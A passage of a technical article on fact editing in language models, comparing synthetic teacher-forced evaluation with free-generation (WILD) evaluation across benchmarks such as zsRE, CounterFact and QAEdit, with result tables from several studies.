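# Synthetic and realistic tests of fact editing in language models

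## How a fact is edited into a model and how the edit is usually tested

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model picks up facts as it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining the model for every correction would cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact and leave everything else as it was.

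Papers on these methods routinely report success on nearly every edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models answer roughly as they would for a user. The average success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier work. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Much of the difference comes from details that results tables rarely show, such as whether the model had to write the answer by itself.

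### One edit, written out

Yang and colleagues drew their benchmark, QAEdit, from existing question-answering datasets. One of its records concerns Grete Stern:

| Part of the record | Text | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Makes the edit, and tests it afterwards |
| Target answer | Horacio Coppola | The answer the edit should install |
| Reworded prompt | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Tests whether the edit survives new wording |
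| Locality prompt | When was the clock tower built in London? | Tests whether an unrelated answer (1859) stays put |

An edit changes a triple $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$. In this example, the subject $s$ is Grete Stern and the relation $r$ is marriage. The original answer $o$ is the one the model gave or preferred before the edit, and $o^*$ is the target answer. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish edits that replace an answer the model already has from edits that add an answer it lacks.

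Nearly every study measures reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability, called efficacy in some papers, is the share of edits after which the model gives the target answer to the edit prompt itself. Generalization is the share after which it also gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is the extent to which its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

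Portability is the most demanding of the four because the model must use the new fact in further reasoning. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, give an example in which the edit changes the origin of jazz to Indonesia. The portability question asks in which country the genre played by Hamid Drake arose, so the model has to combine the edit with the fact that Drake plays jazz. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark to test such consequences. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, his country of residence may have to change too. They found that methods that edit a single fact well often fail to update the facts that follow from it. QAEdit leaves portability out, on the reasoning that a method that fails on the plain question is very unlikely to pass the harder one.

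### Ways of making the change

The most direct way to edit a fact is to fine-tune the model on the new answer. This can change other facts too, so constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight may move. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this method as a baseline in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, keeping each weight they tuned in GPT-2 XL (a model with 1.5 billion parameters) within 0.0005 of its old value. Recent comparisons use the variant FT-M, which computes the training loss over the tokens of the target answer. Its predecessor, FT-L, used only the prediction at the last token to raise the probability of the whole answer.

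MEND trains an auxiliary network to convert the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a weight change better suited to an edit. Each edit then takes around a tenth of a second, but the auxiliary network must first be trained for hours or days.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method Meng and colleagues introduced, begins by locating the fact. They garbled the subject's name inside the network, restored internal states, and looked for those that brought the right answer back. Besides an unsurprising effect just before the answer, they found a strong one in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one such layer as a lookup table. A key vector $k_*$ stands for the subject, an optimization finds a value vector $v_*$ that makes the target answer probable, and the edit is

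$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_* .$$

$C$ holds statistics of keys computed from Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap $v_* - Wk_*$. The edited matrix has the smallest least-squares error on the other stored pairs of any matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. MEMIT spreads the same kind of update over several layers, which lets it write thousands of facts in one batch.

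To compute $k_*$ and $v_*$, ROME puts short random texts in front of the subject so that the edit does not depend on the subject opening the prompt. When Meng and colleagues left these texts out, their combined score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding 50-token texts to the short ones raised it only to 89.3. So at least one standard editor already accounts for prefix context (text before the test prompt), which matters for later discussions of missing context. But random text is very different from an instruction or an earlier turn of conversation, and a three-point gain on bare prompts is little evidence of how well an edit works after either.

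GRACE and WISE leave the pretrained weights unchanged and store new facts in an external memory. GRACE writes each edit into a codebook of internal states and retrieves the entry for relevant queries. WISE adds a side memory for edited content, and a router selects either that memory or the original weights for each question. Both methods are meant for long streams of edits and depend on detecting when a question concerns an edited fact.

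In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt ahead of the question and leaves the model itself unchanged. The edit lasts only as long as the fact stays in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues included a simple version as a baseline, and it got the best scores on their benchmark, ahead of the methods that rewrite parameters. Yang and colleagues deliberately left in-context editing out of their tests, so their figures cover only edits that are supposed to persist without the fact in the prompt.

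### zsRE and CounterFact

Most published success rates come from two older benchmarks. One of them, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact, a rewording and an unrelated question. A typical record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the target answer 1958.

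Papers disagree about whether the facts in zsRE are true. Meng and colleagues write that all its records contain true facts, while Yang and colleagues describe its entries as counterfactual. The records allow both readings. One that appears in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) asks which university Watts Humphrey attended and gives both an answer, the Illinois Institute of Technology, and an alternative, the University of Michigan. A study can edit either answer into a model. Jung and colleagues, for instance, use zsRE to teach a model that OpenCV was written in Java, which is false. A zsRE score may therefore measure success at correcting a model or at misinforming it, depending on the study.

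zsRE's locality questions are also too easy to pass, because they come from a huge pool of unrelated facts, while an edit tends to damage facts about close neighbours of the subject. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL without the cap, its zsRE locality score fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent, but its share of correct preferences on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

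That second measurement comes from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to which the unedited model gives low probability. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is the unfinished sentence "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Two rewordings of this prompt test generalization, and the locality prompts concern other organizations with headquarters in Ankara, such as TRT Haber, whose location the edit should not change.

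The original criterion for success on CounterFact is a comparison of two probabilities. For a prompt $x$, an edit succeeds if

$$P(o^* \mid x) > P(o \mid x),$$

and for a neighbouring subject the inequality has to run the other way. Nothing here obliges the model to produce the target answer. Suppose that after an edit the model gives Glasgow 2 percent, Ankara 1 percent and Istanbul 60 percent. The edit counts as a success, and a user would read "Istanbul". *See the Unseen* (2024) accordingly keeps two scores for reworded prompts, one for beating the original answer and a stricter one for being the most probable answer of all.

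Meng and colleagues did report the average margin alongside the success rate. On reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded in 96.4 percent of cases, and the target answer led the original by an average of 62.7 percentage points. MEND succeeded in 65.4 percent, with an average lead of only 12.2 points. Even before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the original one in 22.2 percent of the records. The comparison with the original answer is still in use, and *MetaKE* (2026) adopts it as common practice.

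CounterFact has also included free generation from the beginning, in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens after a prompt such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including". The scoring doesn't check whether the text is correct. A consistency score compares its vocabulary with Wikipedia articles on subjects that really have the new property, and a fluency score drops when short word sequences repeat. Meng and colleagues also had 15 volunteers compare such texts, and the volunteers found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning, a loss the automatic fluency score had missed. KE, a forerunner of MEND, had an efficacy of 84.3 percent on CounterFact, but in one of the printed samples, a model edited with KE to make Pierre Curie's field medicine produced a sentence that ended by repeating the word "medicine" over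 and over.

### How bare the older prompts really are

Later critics describe the usual tests as context-free, meaning that no text precedes the prompts. This is true of the edit prompts, but probably not, or at least not always, of CounterFact's reworded prompts.

Meng and colleagues describe CounterFact's reworded prompts as alternative templates for the same relation, and the Gazi University record in their paper has two rewordings with no added text. *Joint Knowledge Editing*, however, describes the paraphrases as made both by rewording and by putting unrelated text in front. *STEAM* (2025) gives an example of this from CounterFactPlus, a set of 1,031 records selected from CounterFact and extended. The edit makes Skype an Apple product, and the reworded prompt opens with a sentence about someone who moved to Edmonton at the age of seven. Two independent papers report the unrelated text,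 and the Gazi University record is only one example, so many of the reworded prompts probably contain an irrelevant sentence, though none of these papers makes clear how many.

A low generalization score on CounterFact may be due to the new wording, the unrelated sentence before it, or both. The rewordings printed from zsRE have no such sentence.

Some locality tests also put context before the prompt. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) puts the edited statement before the neighbouring question, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". Because the prompt mentions Rome, an edited model may be more likely to place the Louvre there too. Older benchmarks mostly lack the kind of context a user brings, such as an instruction.

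### Teacher forcing, free generation and the match ratio

On zsRE, and in most recent comparisons on any dataset, the score depends on how the answer comes out token by token. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_L)$ the tokens of the target answer. Under teacher forcing, the model's prediction at position $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}),$$

where $y^*_{<j}$ stands for the correct earlier tokens. Whatever the model predicted at the previous position, the test replaces it with the right token before asking for the next. In free generation (the papers' term for the decoding part is autoregressive decoding) the model has only its own output to build on:

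$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x,\, \hat{y}_{<j}).$$

The match ratio is the share of positions at which prediction and target agree,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j = y^*_j\right],$$

and a benchmark reports its average over all edits. Since teacher forcing produces exactly one prediction per target token, the output also has the correct length by construction.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". They treat the target answer, "BC Jean and Toby Gad", as five tokens.

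| Supplied after the question | Model's prediction | Target token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | no |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

The edit scores 3/5. Read downwards, the predictions form "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", but the model never wrote that string, because it predicted each word from a different supplied beginning. When the model in the illustration generates its own answer, with some context before the question, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and stops. An LLM judge (a second language model that marks answers right or wrong) gives this 0. The illustration changes the prompt and the marking as well as the decoding, but marking word by word would also give this answer 0, because none of its words matches the target at the same position.

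Before making any edits, Jung and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct already had a teacher-forced score of 0.331 for the new, false answers in zsRE. This is probably because the test supplies the earlier tokens of each answer. In the Watts Humphrey record, if the target is "University of Michigan" and the test supplies "University", nearly any model will predict "of" next, whatever it has stored about Humphrey. A reported score of 60 percent on this test is therefore much weaker evidence of a successful edit than it sounds.

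Teacher forcing inflates the score only when an answer is partly wrong. If the prompt is the same and the most probable token is chosen each time, a model that matches the target perfectly under teacher forcing also matches it perfectly in free generation, and vice versa, because each correct token gives the model the same context for the next one. Teacher forcing also hides whatever the model would have written after the last target token, so even an edited model with a perfect score may give the right name and then repeat itself or add a false statement.

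Teacher forcing seems to have spread somewhat by accident. Yang and colleagues found it in the published evaluation code of ROME and of IKE, an in-context editing method, and later projects copied it from there. EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit for running and comparing editors, also used it and added an option for free generation only after their study. The scoring of CounterFact changed as well. Yang and colleagues use the term "synthetic evaluation" for the field's common recipe of bare prompts, teacher forcing, output cut at the target's length, and the match ratio, and they apply it to both CounterFact and zsRE. A reliability of 0.99 on CounterFact in a recent table is therefore an average share of matching tokens, while the 99.1 percent that Meng and colleagues reported for MEND in 2022 is the share of edits in which one probability exceeded another.

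## The same edits scored under two protocols: the QAEdit study

Comparing success rates from different papers reveals little about the effect of any one criterion. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the same edits twice, once with the synthetic protocol and once with their own, called WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding). They ran both protocols on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, which they built for the purpose.

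### QAEdit and the choice of questions

QAEdit has 19,249 items: 3,610 from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), 11,313 from TriviaQA, and 4,326 from SimpleQA (OpenAI's hard set of short factual questions). These datasets contain only questions and answers, but editors such as ROME also require the words that name the subject to be marked, and the usual tests require a rewording and an unrelated question. GPT-4 picked out the subjects and wrote the rewordings, and Yang and colleagues checked some of the rewordings by hand. They took the unrelated questions from zsRE's locality set, whose questions are too easy to pass.

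The study uses only the questions that each model got wrong before editing, which left 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. Each edit corrects an error, so a right answer afterwards is good evidence that the edit worked. The other two benchmarks, with 10,000 records each, have no such filter, and this can matter on zsRE. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the dataset's own annotated answers as targets on about 1,000 zsRE questions. According to an LLM judge, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gave the target answer to 34 percent of them.

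The filter also offers a rough check on the WILD protocol. Unedited models answered between 34 and 47 percent of QAEdit correctly, and Yang and colleagues seem to have sorted the questions with the same kind of question-answering test that they used after the edits. If so, ordinary models pass that test fairly often, and the low scores after editing can't be explained by a test that no model can pass. But the filter may also have counted a model as wrong when it knew an answer and rambled on after it. An edit would then have to stop the rambling as well as supply the fact.

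Yang and colleagues used the EasyEdit toolkit to test six methods: FT-M, MEND, ROME (in a corrected version called C-ROME), MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b's architecture, which leaves 17 combinations of method and model. Each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with one another. This is the easiest condition for an editing method, and most of these methods fail almost completely after 1,000 edits in a row to the same model.

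### The four parts of each protocol

| Part | Synthetic evaluation | WILD evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question with a short instruction before it |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Stopping | After as many tokens as the target has | At a full stop, a line break or the model's own end marker |
| Scoring | Match ratio | LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) or exact match |

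Yang and colleagues call the WILD prompt "context-guided", but it contains very little context. It consists of the instruction "Please answer the question:", the question after "Q:", and then "A:" for the model to continue. It has no sample answers, earlier conversation or document. Yang and colleagues use it to represent the many contexts of practical use. They expect richer prompts to do more harm, which is plausible but can't be shown by testing a four-word instruction.

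The judge receives the question, the target answer and the model's output, and returns either "correct" or "incorrect". Its instructions include worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer passes if it gives both names, in either order or in a full sentence. It fails if it gives only one name, adds a third child, or gives the right names and then repeats them several times.

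The rule on repetition is debatable. A user who reads a correct name four times has still learned it, and the edit has changed what the model outputs first. A company deploying the model would probably agree with the judge, because repetitive answers make a product worse. WILD evaluation therefore measures whether the edited model gives a clean, correct answer, which is a stricter test than whether the model has absorbed the new fact. The exact-match version, which Yang and colleagues call WILD-em, is cheaper to run but accepts less variation in wording.

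### What happened to the success rates

These are the reliability scores on QAEdit, in percent, with the synthetic score first and the WILD score second:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 61.1 | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | not run |
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
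| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

The paper's headline figures come from the Llama-2-7b-chat column, where the six WILD scores average 38.5 percent and the six synthetic scores average 96.8 percent. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues present 96.8 percent as the level reported in earlier work, but it matches the average of their own synthetic scores for the same model and questions. This makes the comparison stronger than the abstract suggests, because results from other papers would have involved different models and datasets.

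The 38.5 percent average also depends on which six methods it includes. GRACE scores 1.2 percent, and the other five average about 46 percent. Excluding WISE, the other memory-based method, as well leaves the four methods that change the weights, which average 52 percent. Someone free to choose the method would therefore do better than 38.5 percent. The best QAEdit result is ROME's 69.1 percent on Llama-3-8b, which still leaves about three in ten errors uncorrected, even though each edit targeted a specific error.

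QAEdit is harder than the older benchmarks, so perhaps the dataset caused the fall and the protocol had little to do with it. The averages over all the models count against this. The last column leaves out GRACE and WISE:

| Benchmark | Synthetic, all methods | WILD, all methods | WILD, weight-changing methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 64.4 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 77.9 |
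| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 56.4 |

Switching from synthetic evaluation to WILD lowers scores by 41 to 57 percentage points on every benchmark. Changing the dataset changes them by less than one point under synthetic evaluation and at most 17 points under WILD, so the dataset does have an effect, which the synthetic protocol hid. Scores probably fall least on CounterFact because many of its targets are very short, such as the name of a city, so teacher forcing reveals little of the answer. But the comparison changes all four parts of the protocol at once and can't show how much each contributes. Yang and colleagues examined this in a separate controlled study.

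The order of the methods changes as well. FT-M gets a perfect synthetic score on every model and benchmark, but its WILD scores range from 44.1 to 91.6 percent. With Mistral-7b on zsRE, FT-M has the highest synthetic score of the six methods and ROME the lowest (75.7 percent), yet ROME scores 60.8 percent under WILD and FT-M only 44.1.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), an independent comparison, found less change in how editors ranked. It applied several scoring methods to the same edited versions of two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and most of the time the methods ranked the editors alike. The accuracy figures, however, varied with the scoring method. On MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions chain several facts together, MEMIT barely beat the unedited model when the score came from the most probable tokens. When GPT-J could generate 20 tokens freely, MEMIT's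 accuracy was three times as high. Free generation can therefore raise a score if a correct answer anywhere in the first 20 tokens earns credit. WILD's judge instead reads everything up to the stopping point and gives no credit if the model adds something false.

### Results that do not fit a general collapse

On CounterFact, some methods still score well under WILD evaluation. With Llama-3-8b, ROME still scores 87.7 percent, MEMIT 88.2 and FT-M 91.6. MEMIT on Mistral-7b drops 7.5 points, from 96.2 to 88.7 percent. The edited models produced these false answers without being given them and stopped in time, so weight edits can work even when the test doesn't supply the answer, despite the study's headline result.

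FT-M has the best WILD reliability in the whole comparison, but on Llama-3-8b a single edit also changes many answers it should leave alone. Its locality there under WILD is about 60 percent on zsRE and QAEdit. On CounterFact, where the test questions concern close neighbours of the subject, locality is 13.8 percent, so most of the neighbouring answers changed. Yang and colleagues describe locality after single edits as consistently strong, and for most methods it is. GRACE leaves every unrelated answer unchanged, and ROME's locality never falls below 83.9 percent under either protocol.

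The synthetic scores were less uniformly high for generalization than for reliability. On CounterFact's reworded prompts, average generalization was only 40.5 percent under the synthetic protocol and 28.3 percent under WILD. It fell from 79.2 to 40.0 percent on zsRE and from 77.9 to 35.1 percent on QAEdit. The synthetic CounterFact scores were already grounds for doubt, with ROME scoring between 42 and 47 percent on the three models. Meng and colleagues had reported 96.4 percent for ROME on such prompts. They used an older model, but much of the gap must be due to their looser criterion, which required only that the model rate the target as more probable than the original answer.

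In five of the 17 combinations, CounterFact generalization is higher under WILD than under synthetic evaluation. For example, ROME on Llama-3-8b rises from 42.2 to 49.1 percent, and MEMIT on Mistral-7b from 53.9 to 58.3. The match ratio is probably too strict in these cases. It requires the target's first token to come immediately after the prompt, so a model that would have written "the city of Glasgow" gets no credit for a one-token target, while a judge reading the whole answer accepts it. The synthetic protocol usually overstates an editor's success, but it can also understate it when the model words the answer differently.

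WISE did badly, but not as badly as Yang and colleagues report. They write that the reliability and generalization of both GRACE and WISE drop below 5 percent. GRACE's reliability is below 5 percent everywhere, but only four of WISE's 18 WILD scores are, all of them with Mistral-7b. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE reaches 52.1 percent reliability on CounterFact and 21.6 percent on QAEdit.

Under WILD, GRACE gets 1.2 to 1.8 percent of QAEdit's edit prompts right and 8.0 to 10.3 percent of the rewordings, although an edit should work best on the wording that made it. Most likely, GRACE seldom retrieves the stored fact when an instruction precedes the question, so the model answers as if it had not been edited. An unedited model would fail nearly all the edit prompts, because Yang and colleagues chose questions it had failed, and it would get a few of the rewordings right because a new wording sometimes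 helps. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline of both methods mainly to false statements that follow a correct answer. That seems doubtful for GRACE, and their own controlled study counts against it. If the retrieval explanation is right, an unedited model would also score roughly 8 to 10 percent on QAEdit's rewordings, and WISE's 6.4 to 13.8 percent is hardly any better.

### How teacher forcing spread through shared code

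Lower compute requirements may be part of the reason so many projects used teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing lets the model make all its predictions in a single pass. Free generation needs a new step for every token, and an LLM judge requires running a second model.

ROME's published script for scoring zsRE edits builds its test inputs by adding the target's tokens to the prompt. IKE's script puts the target after the demonstrations and the question, with the same effect. Yang and colleagues cite four later works that inherited the practice, apparently by oversight. They include the paper that introduced WISE and a study of whether editing can correct hallucinations.

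EasyEdit probably did more than any single paper to make the practice standard, since researchers can use it to run many editors and score them with the same functions. ZJUNLP, the group that maintains the toolkit, documents the match ratio as the measure of both reliability and generalization. EasyEdit measures locality similarly, as the share of output tokens that an edit leaves unchanged. If an edit changes one token of three, the score is 66.67, even if the change makes a true answer false.

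In January 2025 EasyEdit's maintainers moved the evaluation of CKnowEdit, a Chinese editing dataset, to an LLM judge. On 4 March 2025, shortly after the first version of the QAEdit paper, they added the paper's protocol alongside the token-level one, describing it as closer to real-world requirements and thanking Yang for contributing the code. EasyEdit's README, with news entries up to July 2026, still includes older zsRE results for LLaMA-2-7B, which give a reliability of 94.24 percent for MEND and 92.45 percent for ROME. On the chat version of that model, Yang and colleagues measured 28.8 percent for MEND and 74.1 percent for ROME under WILD. Someone choosing between the two from the README would slightly favor MEND, even though it did far worse than ROME in free generation.

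Later studies have begun to follow the new protocol. Jung and colleagues treat free generation as a core measure, citing Yang and colleagues. *CrispEdit* (2026), which introduces another editing method, uses WILD for all but one of its editing comparisons. It scores each edit both on the bare question and with the instruction and "Q: ... A:" frame, so readers can separate the effect of the frame from that of the rest of the protocol.

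### Stated limits and published responses

Yang and colleagues call their study an existence proof of faults in evaluation, and they did not try to cover every method or model. It shows that a high synthetic score can go with a low rate of usable answers, but it doesn't give a success rate for model editing in general. The largest of the three models tested has 8 billion parameters, and all three date from 2023 or 2024. The study offers no remedy beyond suggestions such as using the model's own uncertainty to decide when an answer should end.

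Some prominent researchers in the field conceded the main point within months. In *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, an online progress report, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss AlphaEdit, a popular method that confines each weight change to directions that should not affect other stored facts. They cite its 91.13 percent accuracy on reworded prompts after many edits to Llama-3-8B, but add that the edited model's output in real use remains unsatisfactory. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they attribute the gap to benchmarks that ask single, direct questions. After an edit that changes a company's chief executive, they write, a model may answer "Who is the CEO of X?" correctly but go back to the old name when the same fact comes up in a story. Yang and colleagues kept the questions simple and still saw scores fall by half, so harder benchmarks alone would not fix the problem if they still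 used teacher forcing.

The nearest thing to a published reply is the paper by Gu and colleagues. They accept that teacher forcing inflates scores, and their own measurements on zsRE agree. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two other recent methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, making the edits one after another in the same model. Efficacy came out as follows, in percent:

| Editor | With teacher forcing | Exact match in free generation | LLM judge, with instruction |
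|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Scores for the edited models are 18 to 31 points higher under teacher forcing than under exact match, and the unedited model's score is nearly 28 points higher. These editing methods are newer than the six in the QAEdit study, so the inflation is not limited to those six. AlphaEdit scores 84.4 percent with the judge, far above the headline average of 38.5 percent, which is another reason not to treat that average as a fixed limit on what editing can do. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, however, because the unedited model already passes a third of Gu's questions.

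Most target answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while templates such as the one from the QAEdit study often let the output run to 512. Gu and colleagues argue that using a judge to mark such short answers inside such long texts introduces significant bias, but their table doesn't settle the matter. The judge gives AlphaEdit and the unedited model higher scores than exact match does, but gives RLEdit lower ones, and the prompt changes along with the marking method.

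The objection also leaves out the stopping rule. Under WILD an output ends at the first full stop or line break, so it can reach 512 tokens only if the model produces neither. In many of those cases the protocol should count the excess length as a fault. The objection is stronger when a long output gives the right answer early and the judge has to decide how much the rest should count. *CrispEdit* reduces this problem by capping generation at 40 tokens, which leaves the judge much less extra text to read. The limit can change the score, because a false statement that starts at the fiftieth token counts against an edit under the 512-token limit but is never generated under the 40-token limit.

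## How much of the drop comes from the prompt, the decoding, the stopping rule and the metric

The QAEdit comparison changed the prompt, the decoding, the stopping rule and the metric together. Yang and colleagues then ran a smaller controlled study, changing one part at a time to find out what each contributes. They edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 random QAEdit questions with five of the six methods, leaving out MEND. The only context was again the short instruction with its "Q:" and "A:" labels.

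Four parts with two settings each would give 16 combinations, but many of them can't exist. Teacher forcing fixes the length of the output, and the match ratio needs an output exactly as long as the target. A test therefore has to switch to free generation and to another metric before it can let the model stop by itself. Only the prompt can change at any point. That leaves eight combinations, with these reliability scores in percent:

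| Decoding, stopping, metric | Prompt | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, target length, match ratio | bare | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| | instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, target length, match ratio | bare | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| | instruction | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Free generation, target length, LLM judge | bare | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
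| | instruction | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Free generation, natural stopping, LLM judge | bare | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| | instruction | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The paper also gives a second pair of values, 78.3 and 70.4, for ROME and MEMIT with the instruction, the target's length and a judge. These equal the two methods' exact-match scores, so they are probably a copying error.

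### Adding the instruction first

FT-M scores 100 percent when every part of the test is synthetic. Adding the instruction lowers the score to 93.7 percent, then free generation lowers it to 80.0, the LLM judge to 75.1 and natural stopping to 52.8. With the changes made in this order, the stopping rule accounts for 22.3 of the 47.2 points lost, the decoding for 13.7, the instruction for 6.3 and the metric for 4.9. The instruction's share is about an eighth of the loss, but this does not establish that context causes an eighth of the problem.

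The instruction alone lowers GRACE's score from 99.8 percent to 41.2, before the model has to build on any of its own tokens. The later changes lower it to 3.6, 0.3 and then 0.0. The edit probably contributes little even to the 41.2 percent, because the test still supplies the correct earlier tokens, and an unedited model gets many matches that way. GRACE's synthetic score with this model was similar, at 36.6 percent, on reworded QAEdit questions, where it also seems to miss the stored fact.

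With the instruction in place, GRACE gets only 0.3 percent of the answers right, even when the test cuts the output at the target's length. Yang and colleagues' main explanation for GRACE's failure, that the model adds false statements after a correct answer, therefore can't be right in this case. Their explanation does fit the bare question, where GRACE gets 99.2 percent right at the target's length and 30.1 percent when the model stops by itself.

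### Adding the instruction last

With a bare question, FT-M stays at 100 percent under free generation and under the judge. Natural stopping then lowers the score by 79.8 points to 20.2 percent, and adding the instruction raises it by 32.6 points to 52.8 percent. The start and end points are the same as before, but now only the stopping rule lowers the score.

The same change of prompt has these effects, in percentage points, depending on the rest of the test:

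| Rest of the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, target length, match ratio | −6.3 | −5.5 | −5.8 | −58.6 | −7.0 |
| Free generation, target length, match ratio | −20.0 | −11.6 | −14.3 | −96.0 | −17.3 |
| Free generation, target length, LLM judge | −24.9 | −16.5 | −17.9 | −98.9 | −21.8 |
| Free generation, natural stopping, LLM judge | +32.6 | +7.8 | +6.8 | −30.1 | +6.2 |

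No single percentage of the drop can therefore be attributed to context. Averaging FT-M's column gives a loss of about 5 points, which doesn't match the result of any of the four tests. The instruction makes the model less likely to begin with the target answer, but more likely to stop once it has answered. A test that cuts the output at the target's length measures only the first effect, which is harmful. When the model has to stop by itself, the benefit of the second effect outweighs that harm for every method except GRACE.

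Yang and colleagues base their expectation about richer prompts on the teacher-forced evaluation, where the instruction lowers every method's score. Their later figures show that this result depends on the artificial stopping rule. A long conversation before the question might still hurt an edit badly, but a prompt that clarifies the expected form of the answer could help.

*CrispEdit* provides an independent check by reporting WILD scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits. On zsRE, the instruction raises the score for ordinary fine-tuning from 9.9 to 46.8 percent and for AlphaEdit from 48.1 to 70.1 percent. It lowers the score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, from 18.7 to 9.1 percent. On CounterFact, LoRA's score rises from 9.5 to 13.2 percent, so the direction of the effect can differ between datasets for the same method. The sizes of these effects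 are hard to compare with those for single edits because the models carry thousands of edits and some have suffered general damage.

Which method scores best can also depend on the instruction. On WikiBigEdit, a third dataset in the same comparison, AlphaEdit beats CrispEdit by 73.9 to 28.4 percent on the bare question, but with the instruction CrispEdit leads by 77.0 to 72.9. With bare questions, AlphaEdit leads on two of the three datasets, although the paper describes CrispEdit as consistently ahead in editing performance.

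### How firm the step sizes are

Under the same WILD protocol, the same model scored 69.1 percent with ROME and 64.9 percent with MEMIT in the full QAEdit comparison, but 55.6 and 52.9 percent in the controlled study. The differences for FT-M and WISE are smaller, at 3.2 and 1.3 points. A random sample of 3,000 questions should normally score within about two points of the full set, and the synthetic scores agree to within 0.2 points, so something in the free-generation set-up probably differed between the two runs.

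If the higher figures are correct, natural stopping lowered ROME's score by about 10 points when the prompt included the instruction, compared with 23 in the controlled study. It lowered MEMIT's score by about 6 points, less than the 12 that MEMIT lost to free generation. The claim that stopping causes the largest drop is therefore best supported for bare questions, where it lowers each of the five methods' scores by at least 42 points. Yang and colleagues ran the step-by-step study on one model and one benchmark to save resources. They write that the findings hold for other models and datasets, and the main comparison supports this for the overall drop, though not for the size of each step.

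### What free generation and the match ratio each add

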